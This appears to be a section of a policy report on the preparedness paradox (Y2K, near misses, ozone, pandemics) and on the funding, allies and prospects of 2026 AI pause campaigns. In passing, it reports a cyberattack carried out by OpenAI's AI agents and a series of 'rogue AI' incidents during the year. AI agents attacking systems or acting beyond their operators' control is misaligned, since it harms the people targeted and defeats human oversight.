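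It is still unclear how much of the $300 billion was necessary. Even the total is hard to interpret, because some of it bought computers that organizations would soon have needed anyway. Quiggin's case against checking every small system is persuasive. It is weaker for big custom-built systems, where code reviews and tests had found real faults and waiting for a failure could have been very expensive.

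The people who fixed Y2K could safely disband, since a properly repaired program stays repaired. But a few programmers had only postponed the problem by programming computers to read the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and some of those systems failed in January 2020.

### Near misses

A danger can also pass because of luck. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance didn't, such as a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. People often feel safer about the next storm after a near miss, even though luck gives them no reason to.

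In 2011 Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin published two experiments on hurricanes. In the first, they asked about 100 MBA students and other people interested in risk whether they would insure a newly bought house against floods. One group learned nothing about earlier storms, another heard about a near miss the year before, and the third heard about near misses over three seasons, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). People who knew of near misses were less likely to buy insurance. The second experiment found the same pattern in decisions about whether to evacuate. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake.

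How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the research to Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen made riskier decisions afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. If a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner can conclude that the house is safe or that she was nearly killed. Dillon believes these interpretations change how dangerous an event feels more than how likely people think it is.

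A vulnerable near miss may not make people more careful than they were before. According to Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, people in the experiments who heard about one were about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near miss. On this reading, a frightening account of a close call mostly cancels the false reassurance. Sandman makes an exception for very vivid events. At Three Mile Island, little radiation escaped and nobody died, but the public saw it as a serious accident, and the movement against nuclear power grew quickly afterwards.

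Sandman also defends people who find near misses reassuring. A safety engineer may know that one near miss in fifty becomes an accident, so ten more are a warning, but a worker who doesn't know the ratio can reasonably treat hundreds of harmless ones as evidence that the process is safe. Campaigners who publicize close calls therefore first have to show that such events sometimes end badly, which is difficult when the technology is new.

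Evidence from real storms is less clear than evidence from the experiments. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. A study cited by Dillon found that this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as Dorian approached in 2019. They questioned 255 of them again several months after it missed the state, and found that they were less worried about flooding. But people worry less about floods when no hurricane is coming. To show that the miss made them complacent, the researchers would have needed to know how worried they were before Dorian formed.

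Repeated mild experiences may mislead people more than a single escape does. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in Northern California. Residents who got through the first shock without much damage tended to assume the aftershocks would be harmless too.

### What voters reward

If voters don't notice successful prevention, politicians have little reason to pay for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In nearly every county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control projects. They adjusted for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county,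 lasting differences between counties, and national conditions in each election year.

Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimate that a 1 percent rise in relief nationwide, about $122 million over four years, gained the party about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimates were close to zero.

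Preparedness was still a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like levees. These are averages, and the next dollar would have prevented less if the government had already funded the most urgent projects.

From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, which won votes, and $195 million a year on preparedness.

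| Federal spending per person | Three years before the 1988 election | Three years before the 2004 election |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | $5.00 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness, without firefighting grants | $1.41 | $0.53 |

The preparedness paradox offers one explanation, since voters can't see the flood damage that a levee prevented. Another possibility is that voters simply like receiving checks. When Healy and Malhotra split up the relief money, they found that voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on the vote, even though people could see the results. Very little preparedness money went directly to individuals, and the estimate for that part is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

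People may also oppose preparedness spending because they lack information. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study which concluded that opposition comes mainly from not knowing the advantages of preparedness over relief, rather than from never having lived through a disaster. This is more encouraging for campaigners, who can supply information more easily than experience.

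### The ozone layer

The international effort to protect the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, has kept its public credit and its funding for almost four decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Public attention then faded, although other uses of the gases kept growing. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA to make it regulate the gases. The Clean Air Act allows citizen lawsuits, so a few lawyers could continue the work after most of the public had moved on.

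Attention returned because British scientists reported in 1985 that the October ozone layer above Halley, their Antarctic research station, had become about a third thinner than in earlier decades. They had recorded ozone there since the 1950s. Two years later, measurements from research aircraft flying through the ozone hole showed that ozone fell where a reactive form of chlorine rose. This linked the damage to its cause, so scientists didn't have to infer the danger from what happened after governments acted.

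Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but it was easy to strengthen. The parties meet every year, and expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers without each country ratifying the change. They agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 moved the deadline for industrial countries to 1996.

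A fund set up in 1990 pays the extra costs of compliance in developing countries, which also received later deadlines. Richer countries replenish it every three years, most recently with $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The regular meetings and payments keep officials and engineers working on the problem whether or not the public is interested.

The industry also had substitutes to sell. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Companies switched first to gases that did less damage to ozone and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's parties agreed to reduce those too. This was a kind of goal succession, and it gave the treaty's institutions work after their first task was mostly finished. AI developers would have no comparable substitute to sell during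 a pause, unless weaker systems earned them almost as much.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly but measurably. According to the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. American government scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, and estimated that it would have been more than a million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 25 years earlier. The size of the hole also depends on the weather, so one good year is weak evidence of recovery. But a team led by Peidong Wang at MIT compared the pattern of recovery with what natural variation could produce, and concluded in 2025 with 95 percent confidence that the fall in ozone-depleting gases was the main cause.

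Monitoring has also detected cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

Some people still cite the ozone hole as a scare that came to nothing, so the preparedness paradox partly applies here too. But the ozone case had big advantages over Y2K because part of the harm had already happened, and anyone with the right instrument could measure it when it returned every spring. Governments considering an AI pause might produce similar evidence by continuing to test existing systems for dangerous abilities and publishing the results.

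### Pandemics

Money for pandemic preparedness rises after an outbreak and then falls. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in fiscal 2002. By 2020 the same grant had shrunk to $675 million, about half as much after inflation. In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money to fight Ebola. When Zika spread two years later, lawmakers took more than seven months to agree on $1.1 billion, and the administration used leftover Ebola money in the meantime.

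COVID-19 did not produce a lasting increase in funding for pandemic preparedness. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on it over seven to ten years. Congress provided nothing on that scale, though in December 2022 it passed a law creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness.

The preparedness paradox doesn't explain this well, because COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. It applies better to places that kept deaths low at first, as Germany had when Drosten made his complaint. In the United States, the deaths were easy to see, but so was the harm from closing schools and businesses, and people disagreed about how many lives the restrictions had saved.

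By March 2023, at least 30 states, nearly all with Republican legislatures, had responded by passing laws that limit what health officials can do next time, according to a count by *The Washington Post*. Ohio legislators overrode the veto of their Republican governor, Mike DeWine, to give themselves the power to cancel health orders. These laws seem to reflect the backlash that Patashnik describes more than a belief that there had been no danger. Their supporters had felt the burden of the restrictions directly and had allies in power. Some also argued that elected legislators should decide on long restrictions, a reasonable position even for someone who took the virus seriously.

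No group like MADD grew out of the pandemic, despite the number of bereaved families. Kristin Urquiza founded Marked By COVID after her father died in 2020. The group campaigned for a national memorial day and help for survivors, but remained small. Drunk driving creates new victims every year, whereas COVID-19 deaths fell sharply after 2022. Americans had also split along party lines over the virus, so a bereaved parent could not count on the sympathy that Candace Lightner received.

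The best-funded new advocates had no members. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied for tens of billions of dollars in federal preparedness spending. Its main backer was his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Washington Post* found that the brothers had spent at least $70 million in about a year on research, campaign donations and other projects related to pandemics. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Gabe stepped down from the group that month.

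The group had lost its main source of income for reasons unrelated to pandemics, which is a risk for any campaign that depends on a few donors. But Congress had already dropped most of the proposed spending before FTX collapsed, when the group could still pay its lobbyists, so money had not been enough. The group had few supporters who would vote against a member of Congress for opposing the spending and, going by Healy and Malhotra's findings, few voters would have rewarded a member for backing it.

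The Trump administration cut back pandemic preparedness in 2025. It left the new White House office almost without staff, and in August it canceled nearly $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed fastest against COVID-19. In its fiscal 2026 budget, it proposed ending the preparedness grant to health departments and a separate program for hospitals. Congress kept the grant in the spending law it passed early in 2026. The money goes to every state, which gives members of both parties a reason to protect it even when their voters aren't thinking about pandemics.

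## Campaigns for an AI pause in 2026: money, members and allies

Groups that campaign for an AI pause have members but little money, unlike Guarding Against Pandemics, which had a rich backer and no members. PauseAI, one of the best known, has groups in more than 15 countries but ran from 2023 to mid-2026 on less than $600,000. Other people who worry about AI spent about 80 times that amount on American elections in the 2026 cycle. Most of the public agrees with the campaigners that AI is advancing too fast, but the issue is not yet very important to most people.

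### What the groups ask for

The main groups want to stop or slow development of the most advanced AI, but their demands differ. Several focus on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed people at nearly everything.

| Group | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty | National chapters, protests, emails to legislators |
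| PauseAI US | A treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI | Local groups, protests, visits to congressional offices |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Briefings and policy proposals for politicians |
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | Open letters and coalitions |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices |

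The Future of Life Institute made the idea of a pause famous in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The companies did not stop. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI that year on Discord, an online chat service. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.

PauseAI sees a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better means if one appeared, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising post by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. They chose one demand because they think a movement can't rally behind a list of carefully hedged policies. PauseAI US also leads with a pause but would count strong regulation as progress. One participant's account of its 2026 conference, *reflections on pausecon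 2026*, describes volunteers asking congressional staff to support a treaty, speak publicly about extinction and back the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill to have the government test advanced systems.

Newer groups are still forming. Writing in *Memo* in November, Grace (2026) proposed a membership group called Firebell, whose members would sign a statement calling AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. They would then "make noise", for example by ringing bells outside AI companies. Grace hopes a single simple statement will keep the message from drifting. The statement could also attract people who disagree about policy, but they would have to agree on a demand before lobbying for it.

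### PauseAI's shortage of money

In their post, da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI had only enough money to last until October 2026, and described what it could do with three different budgets.

| Yearly budget | What PauseAI would do |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | Keep its executive team and hold two training conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Complete the team, help new chapters and expand in Asia |
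| About $3.5 million | Hire five regional organizers and senior lobbyists, buy advertising, and give chapters about ten times as much support |

Even the largest budget among the AI pause campaigns would be modest for a mass movement. The nuclear freeze campaign's national office spent $1.3 million a year at its peak, or more than $4 million in today's money.

It is unclear whether PauseAI raised what it needed by October. Other groups in the movement had already nearly run out of money. In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) had only enough to last the rest of the year, after a grantmaker that had previously given it smaller sums left it out of the main funding round. PauseAI US needed $150,000 to reach the middle of 2025, and one supporter gave 60 percent of that, $90,000, in bitcoin. He intended to give a similar amount to PauseAI. If he did, that gift made up at least 15 percent of PauseAI's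 budget for its first three years.

The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year and had assured funding from PauseAI only until the end of June 2026. The chapter's own appeal had raised about £5,000 as that date approached. Gifts from ordinary supporters have been small elsewhere too. In December 2025, PauseAI tried to raise €21,000 for stipends for at least ten volunteers, or no more than about €2,100 each for the year. The French chapter is the exception, with more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff. Da Rui and Fournes call it PauseAI's first self-sustaining chapter.

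*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) reports that other grassroots groups were also short of money in late November. Gates calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, given its urgency and potential, and thinks new money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Gates also worries that groups used to scarcity may hesitate to do something ambitious when they get the chance. The survey is better evidence that the shortage went beyond PauseAI than of how well the groups perform. Its account of their performance isn't independent, because most groups wrote their own descriptions and Gates used to run one of them.

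### Where the larger sums go

By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates who favor regulation (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*, Axios). Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million. The main industry-backed group had spent only $28.4 million by then (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

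Very little of this money supports a pause directly. Donors told Curi that they cared less about specific policies than about keeping the industry from scaring candidates into silence. A candidate can favor regulation without wanting to halt development. Election spending also mostly stops after the vote, but local chapters still need money to pay their organizers.

Some of the money comes from inside the AI industry. Employees of AI companies have given to safety campaigns. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety. These donors may sincerely want regulation, but a pause would stop their companies' most valuable work.

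Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Curi says it has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Redwood Research, a technical group that helped investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is about 60 times what PauseAI had available over three years.

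Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both sell shares to the public. The estimate covers all causes, not just AI safety. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since listed its shares. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder, are also heavily invested in AI, so a fall in AI companies' value, including one caused by a pause, could shrink many donors' fortunes at once.

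The groups with the boldest demands may also find this money hardest to get. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, publicly criticizes people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, a man she had criticized wrote that he would never give to PauseAI US while she was associated with it. He also refused to fund PauseAI while it shared the name and, in his view, played down the two groups' past ties. Another commenter liked Elmore's independence and was looking for groups that Anthropic's new millionaires were unlikely to fund. Staff at PauseAI US defended her argument that working for these companies is wrong. These comments are too few to show how donors in general feel, but they suggest that the two groups can't easily keep their reputations separate.

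### Protests, chapters and volunteers

A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in what da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest to date. About half of the marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on AI's existing harms.

PauseAI's British organizers estimate that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a London march would match the nearly one million people at the 1982 freeze rally in about seven years, near the end of 2032. Gates thinks little time is left to slow AI, and da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two to three years, so they are counting partly on a sudden event that brings in many people at once.

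The number of chapters has grown too. PauseAI has more than fifteen national groups, and the French one has started ten local groups since December 2025. PauseAI US has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, although that total doesn't show how many still meet. In mid-2026, PauseAI US had three employees to support them.

About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI every month, more than it can take on. Many people who express interest probably never do much. PauseAI earlier counted more than 2,000 members on its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers, about one volunteer for every twenty members.

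How many volunteers stay is unknown. PauseAI couldn't count participation until it introduced Activoice, a tool that lets people email their representatives in under a minute. In mid-2026 it was still setting up a database to record its contacts. Without such records, 200 applications a month could mean either rapid growth or steady replacement of people who leave. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that some early groups ended when one or two key volunteers got busy or moved away. The German chapter now tries to make sure that a local group can survive the loss of its leader.

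PauseAI plans to keep volunteers by having experienced organizers train new ones and by giving each volunteer a clear task. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but those with friends taking part and earlier organizing experience were more likely to go. This is a good reason to recruit through friends. However, McAdam compared people who went for one summer with people who withdrew beforehand, so his study is weaker evidence about who would defend a policy for years.

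Activoice, by contrast, appeals to people because it takes almost no effort. Twelve chapters used it to send thousands of emails before an international AI summit in India. Da Rui and Fournes think legislators mainly notice how many constituents write and how committed they seem. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), a guide for people who want to help, emphasizes personal contact that takes some effort. A one-minute email shows less commitment than a visit, but it could be a useful first step if chapters then ask the sender to do more. PauseAI will need its new database to find out whether that happens.

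### Wide agreement and low salience

According to Wiblin, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want companies to develop it more carefully. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its choice of questions may have affected the result, but the result is consistent with the majorities Wiblin describes.

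Wiblin's main concern is that AI is not yet extremely important to these people. Campaigners see the effect when they meet politicians. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with its position but needed more public support before she could act. An Australian volunteer recalled a politician's aide saying no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. The volunteer found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that about four in five people were worried about AI's negative effects. The volunteer later concluded that worried people don't necessarily contact anyone.

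Some signs in the fall of 2026 suggested that voters were starting to care more about AI. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed banning superintelligence. Hashim and Irwin think a series of incidents involving rogue AI that year had made opposition to regulation hard to defend. But politicians' speeches are only indirect evidence of what voters care about, and concern that grows after an incident could fade if no others follow.

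Voters also backed limits on data centers in the November midterms, according to *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash* (Stan, 2026). This shows that resentment of the industry can affect elections. It is weaker evidence of support for a pause, because people can object to a data center's noise or its effect on electricity bills without having a view on superintelligence.

### Unions, churches and parents

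AI campaigners have found allies well outside the technology world. The organizations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, include:

- the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute
- the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association
- Parents RISE! and David's Legacy Foundation, which work on children's safety
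- PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute

The list also includes both the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. That breadth would help a campaign that needs votes from both parties. But endorsing a declaration takes little effort, and it doesn't commit a union to spend money or mobilize its members for a pause.

The similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body of more than 50 organizations. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded it, but the coalition's projects include designing safer AI systems and creating demand for them, so its members don't necessarily want development to stop.

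Other alliances form to defend existing rules. In June 2026, more than 130 groups signed a letter against a bill that would have kept states from regulating AI, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity. These groups have members and lobbyists that PauseAI lacks, and they are used to watching Congress. They shared an interest in keeping state laws, though, so signing the letter doesn't show that they would support a pause.

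Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may not achieve its aims unless it attracts a wider range of people. Many potential supporters have more immediate worries than extinction. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes campaigns by artists, schoolchildren and housing activists as well as scientists.

Newcomers bring these different worries into the pause groups. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. He sees a real danger that PauseAI could become a general anti-AI group. When people raise data centers, his chapter tries to stick to the facts and bring the conversation back to extinction. His estimate is one organizer's impression of one chapter, but PauseAI US described a similar mix of members in 2024, including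 artists worried about copyright, climate activists and people campaigning against deepfakes.

The groups handle this mix differently. PauseAI US welcomes anyone who wants a pause for any reason. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses fears about jobs to introduce people to catastrophic risks. The French chapter's version won over six partner organizations and led to protests in three cities. Da Rui and Fournes say that at an assembly after the London march, people who had come because of current harms settled on a pause of their own accord. That is encouraging, but people who have just marched together are likely to agree more readily than usual, and PauseAI has no later survey of their views.

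Opponents of data centers are the most awkward allies. They already have local supporters in both Democratic and Republican areas and specific sites to protest against, as the West German anti-nuclear movement did. But da Rui and Fournes don't want the public to see PauseAI as opposed to technology in general, so they plan to keep their distance from broader anti-AI sentiment. This protects their message but gives up some of the people who are already organized.

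### Violence and party politics

In April 2026, an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought scrutiny to groups that describe AI as a threat to human survival. Someone who believes that a company may kill everyone could conclude that violence is justified, even if every organization in the movement rejects it. Da Rui and Fournes write that a link to violence would be catastrophic for PauseAI if it didn't respond quickly. PauseAI's policy is to disown and refuse to work with anyone who advocates violence. Every member signs a code of conduct, and PauseAI can stop a chapter from using its name. These rules let it remove people it knows about, but they can't stop a stranger who has read its warnings from turning to violence.

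Campaigners also disagree about whether to work through a political party. PauseAI and PauseAI US call themselves nonpartisan. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, sees an opening for Democrats because she thinks the public disagrees with Republican leaders about AI. Her group has also opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats warn that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate.

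In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that fear of polarization is overdone, because a politician who adopts a popular position looks better, and the position looks no worse. His main evidence is that President Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism. He therefore wants funders to support groups on both the left and the right, and to stop worrying that one side will refuse their money because they also fund the other.

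His examples show that partisan pressure can sometimes move a president, but he chose two retreats and didn't count the times when Trump ignored similar criticism. They also concern a short fight over an unpopular policy, whereas a pause would have to last through changes of government. The movement against the Iraq war lost many of its Democrats once their party was in charge. Funding groups in both parties would reduce that risk if the Republican groups attract enough supporters of their own.

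## What winning a pause would do to these campaigns

Campaigners could win a pause in three main ways, and each would leave supporters with something different to defend. Companies could delay their own work, a government could order them to stop, or several governments could sign a treaty with inspections. Anthropic provided a modest example of the first on November 30, 2026, when it announced that it had put off training its next model.

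| Win | What supporters would still have to defend | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delay by a company | The company's willingness to wait, again for each new model | Mostly its own employees |
| National law or order | Definitions, the regulator's staff and budget, renewal if the law expires | Evaluators inside the companies, employees, rival companies |
| Verified treaty | Support in every member country, inspectors' access, limits that keep up with the technology | International inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies |

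### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment for the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

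Anthropic's delay in training its latest AI model falls short of an AI pause because the company's other research continues. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), calling Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". The group estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Amodei also promised, less prominently, that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. This wait could matter more, because the group thinks it would delay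 the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up through a period of very rapid progress.

These estimates come from an uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. But the estimates suggest that a supporter who judged the win by its headline would overrate it.

The AI Futures Project's response doesn't show how ordinary supporters will react, since people who study AI risk for a living are among the least likely to relax. In early December the announcement was less than a week old, too recent to have had a measurable effect on donations or volunteering. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, and a few days before that, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These events are evidence of pressure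 on the company, but they happened before the announcement and so can't show how its critics took the news.

Investors seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, although one morning's price can reflect other news too.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that Anthropic is secretly pretraining the model, but it is less convincing against the first commenter's suspicion, because employees would have nothing to report if the gap had always been scheduled. The staff transfers are better evidence of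 good faith, since the company gives something up by making them, whatever its schedule was.

Anthropic can start training in January without breaking any promise. Campaigners who wanted a longer delay would have to dispute Anthropic's judgement that it had met its standard, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

### A national law or order

An executive order is the quickest government action to win, but also the easiest to lose. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This didn't require a vote in Congress, so the order's supporters had no chance to block it there.

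A statute is harder to undo, but what it requires matters as much as how long it lasts. Amodei has proposed a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine advanced models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the companies. The government could block the training or release of a dangerous model. The evaluators would be well placed to notice a breach, but the public would depend on them to report it and on officials to act.

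Such a law would also let development continue whenever a company could show that its safeguards had kept up. Lifland supports testing, embedded evaluators and the power to block, but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is immature. A company and its regulator could both cite test results, and few volunteers could tell who was right. Supporters might mistake the law for a pause and stop campaigning. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be closer to a limit on development.

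Amodei also wants a speed limit, which would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the AI Futures Project's model, the initial wait would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Most of the possible benefit would therefore depend on what the agency did afterwards. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby the agency whenever it reconsidered the wait, and campaigners would need people who could make the opposite case in technical terms.

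### A verified treaty

PauseAI's leaders want a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a permanent body to enforce it. Da Rui and Fournes agree with many of their critics that one country pausing alone is not a long-term solution. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to coordinate.

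A treaty would have the best chance of detecting cheating, because inspectors would look for it and rival governments would have their own reasons to watch. But its limits could weaken even if nobody cheated. Suppose the treaty caps the computing power used to train a model, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could legally train a model that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and campaigners would find it much harder to organize a march for a lower cap than for a pause.

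Verification also doesn't protect an agreement from domestic politics. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. The Senate had not approved that deal as a treaty, but Senate approval, which takes a two-thirds vote, is no guarantee either. George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 from a missile defense treaty that the Senate had approved in 1972.

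An organized movement could make it politically harder for an American president to withdraw from the treaty. It could do much less to influence the Chinese government, because independent campaigners can't organize freely in China. Even if Americans kept up their pressure for years, the treaty could still collapse if Beijing decided to leave.

Supporters might also disagree about when a pause should end. The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Other campaigners would probably see that as surrender. The coalition could therefore split if talks stalled, when politicians would already be under pressure to lift the pause.

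### Donors with money in AI companies

Many AI safety donors hold much of their wealth in AI companies, so a pause could reduce their giving just as work on enforcing the pause began.

Suppose a donor has $100 million, $80 million of it in AI shares, and those shares fall by 60 percent after a pause. She loses $48 million, or 48 percent of her wealth. If she gives away 5 percent of her wealth each year, her giving falls from $5 million to $2.6 million. If she has also promised $2 million a year to groups she already supports, the amount left for new groups falls from $3 million to $600,000, a drop of 80 percent. The funding available to a group seeking its first grant could therefore fall by a larger percentage than the donor's wealth.

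Her loss depends on how much she has moved out of AI beforehand, assuming that her other investments hold their value.

| Share of wealth in AI companies | Loss if AI shares fall 60% | Loss if AI shares fall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48% | 64% |
| 40%, after selling half her shares | 24% | 32% |
| 10% | 6% | 8% |

Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia have fallen 60 percent before, in 2022, as Todd (2024) points out in *AI stocks could crash. And this could have implications for AI safety*. They more than recovered the next year, so donors who could wait lost nothing. After a pause, however, prices might stay low for as long as investors expected the pause to last.

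But a pause might not cause a crash. Companies could keep selling their existing models and stop paying for larger training runs, which might even raise their profits for a while. The rise in Anthropic's shares on November 30 shows that investors can tolerate a short delay. A binding halt would be a much bigger threat to a company whose share price depends on expectations of years of growth. Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

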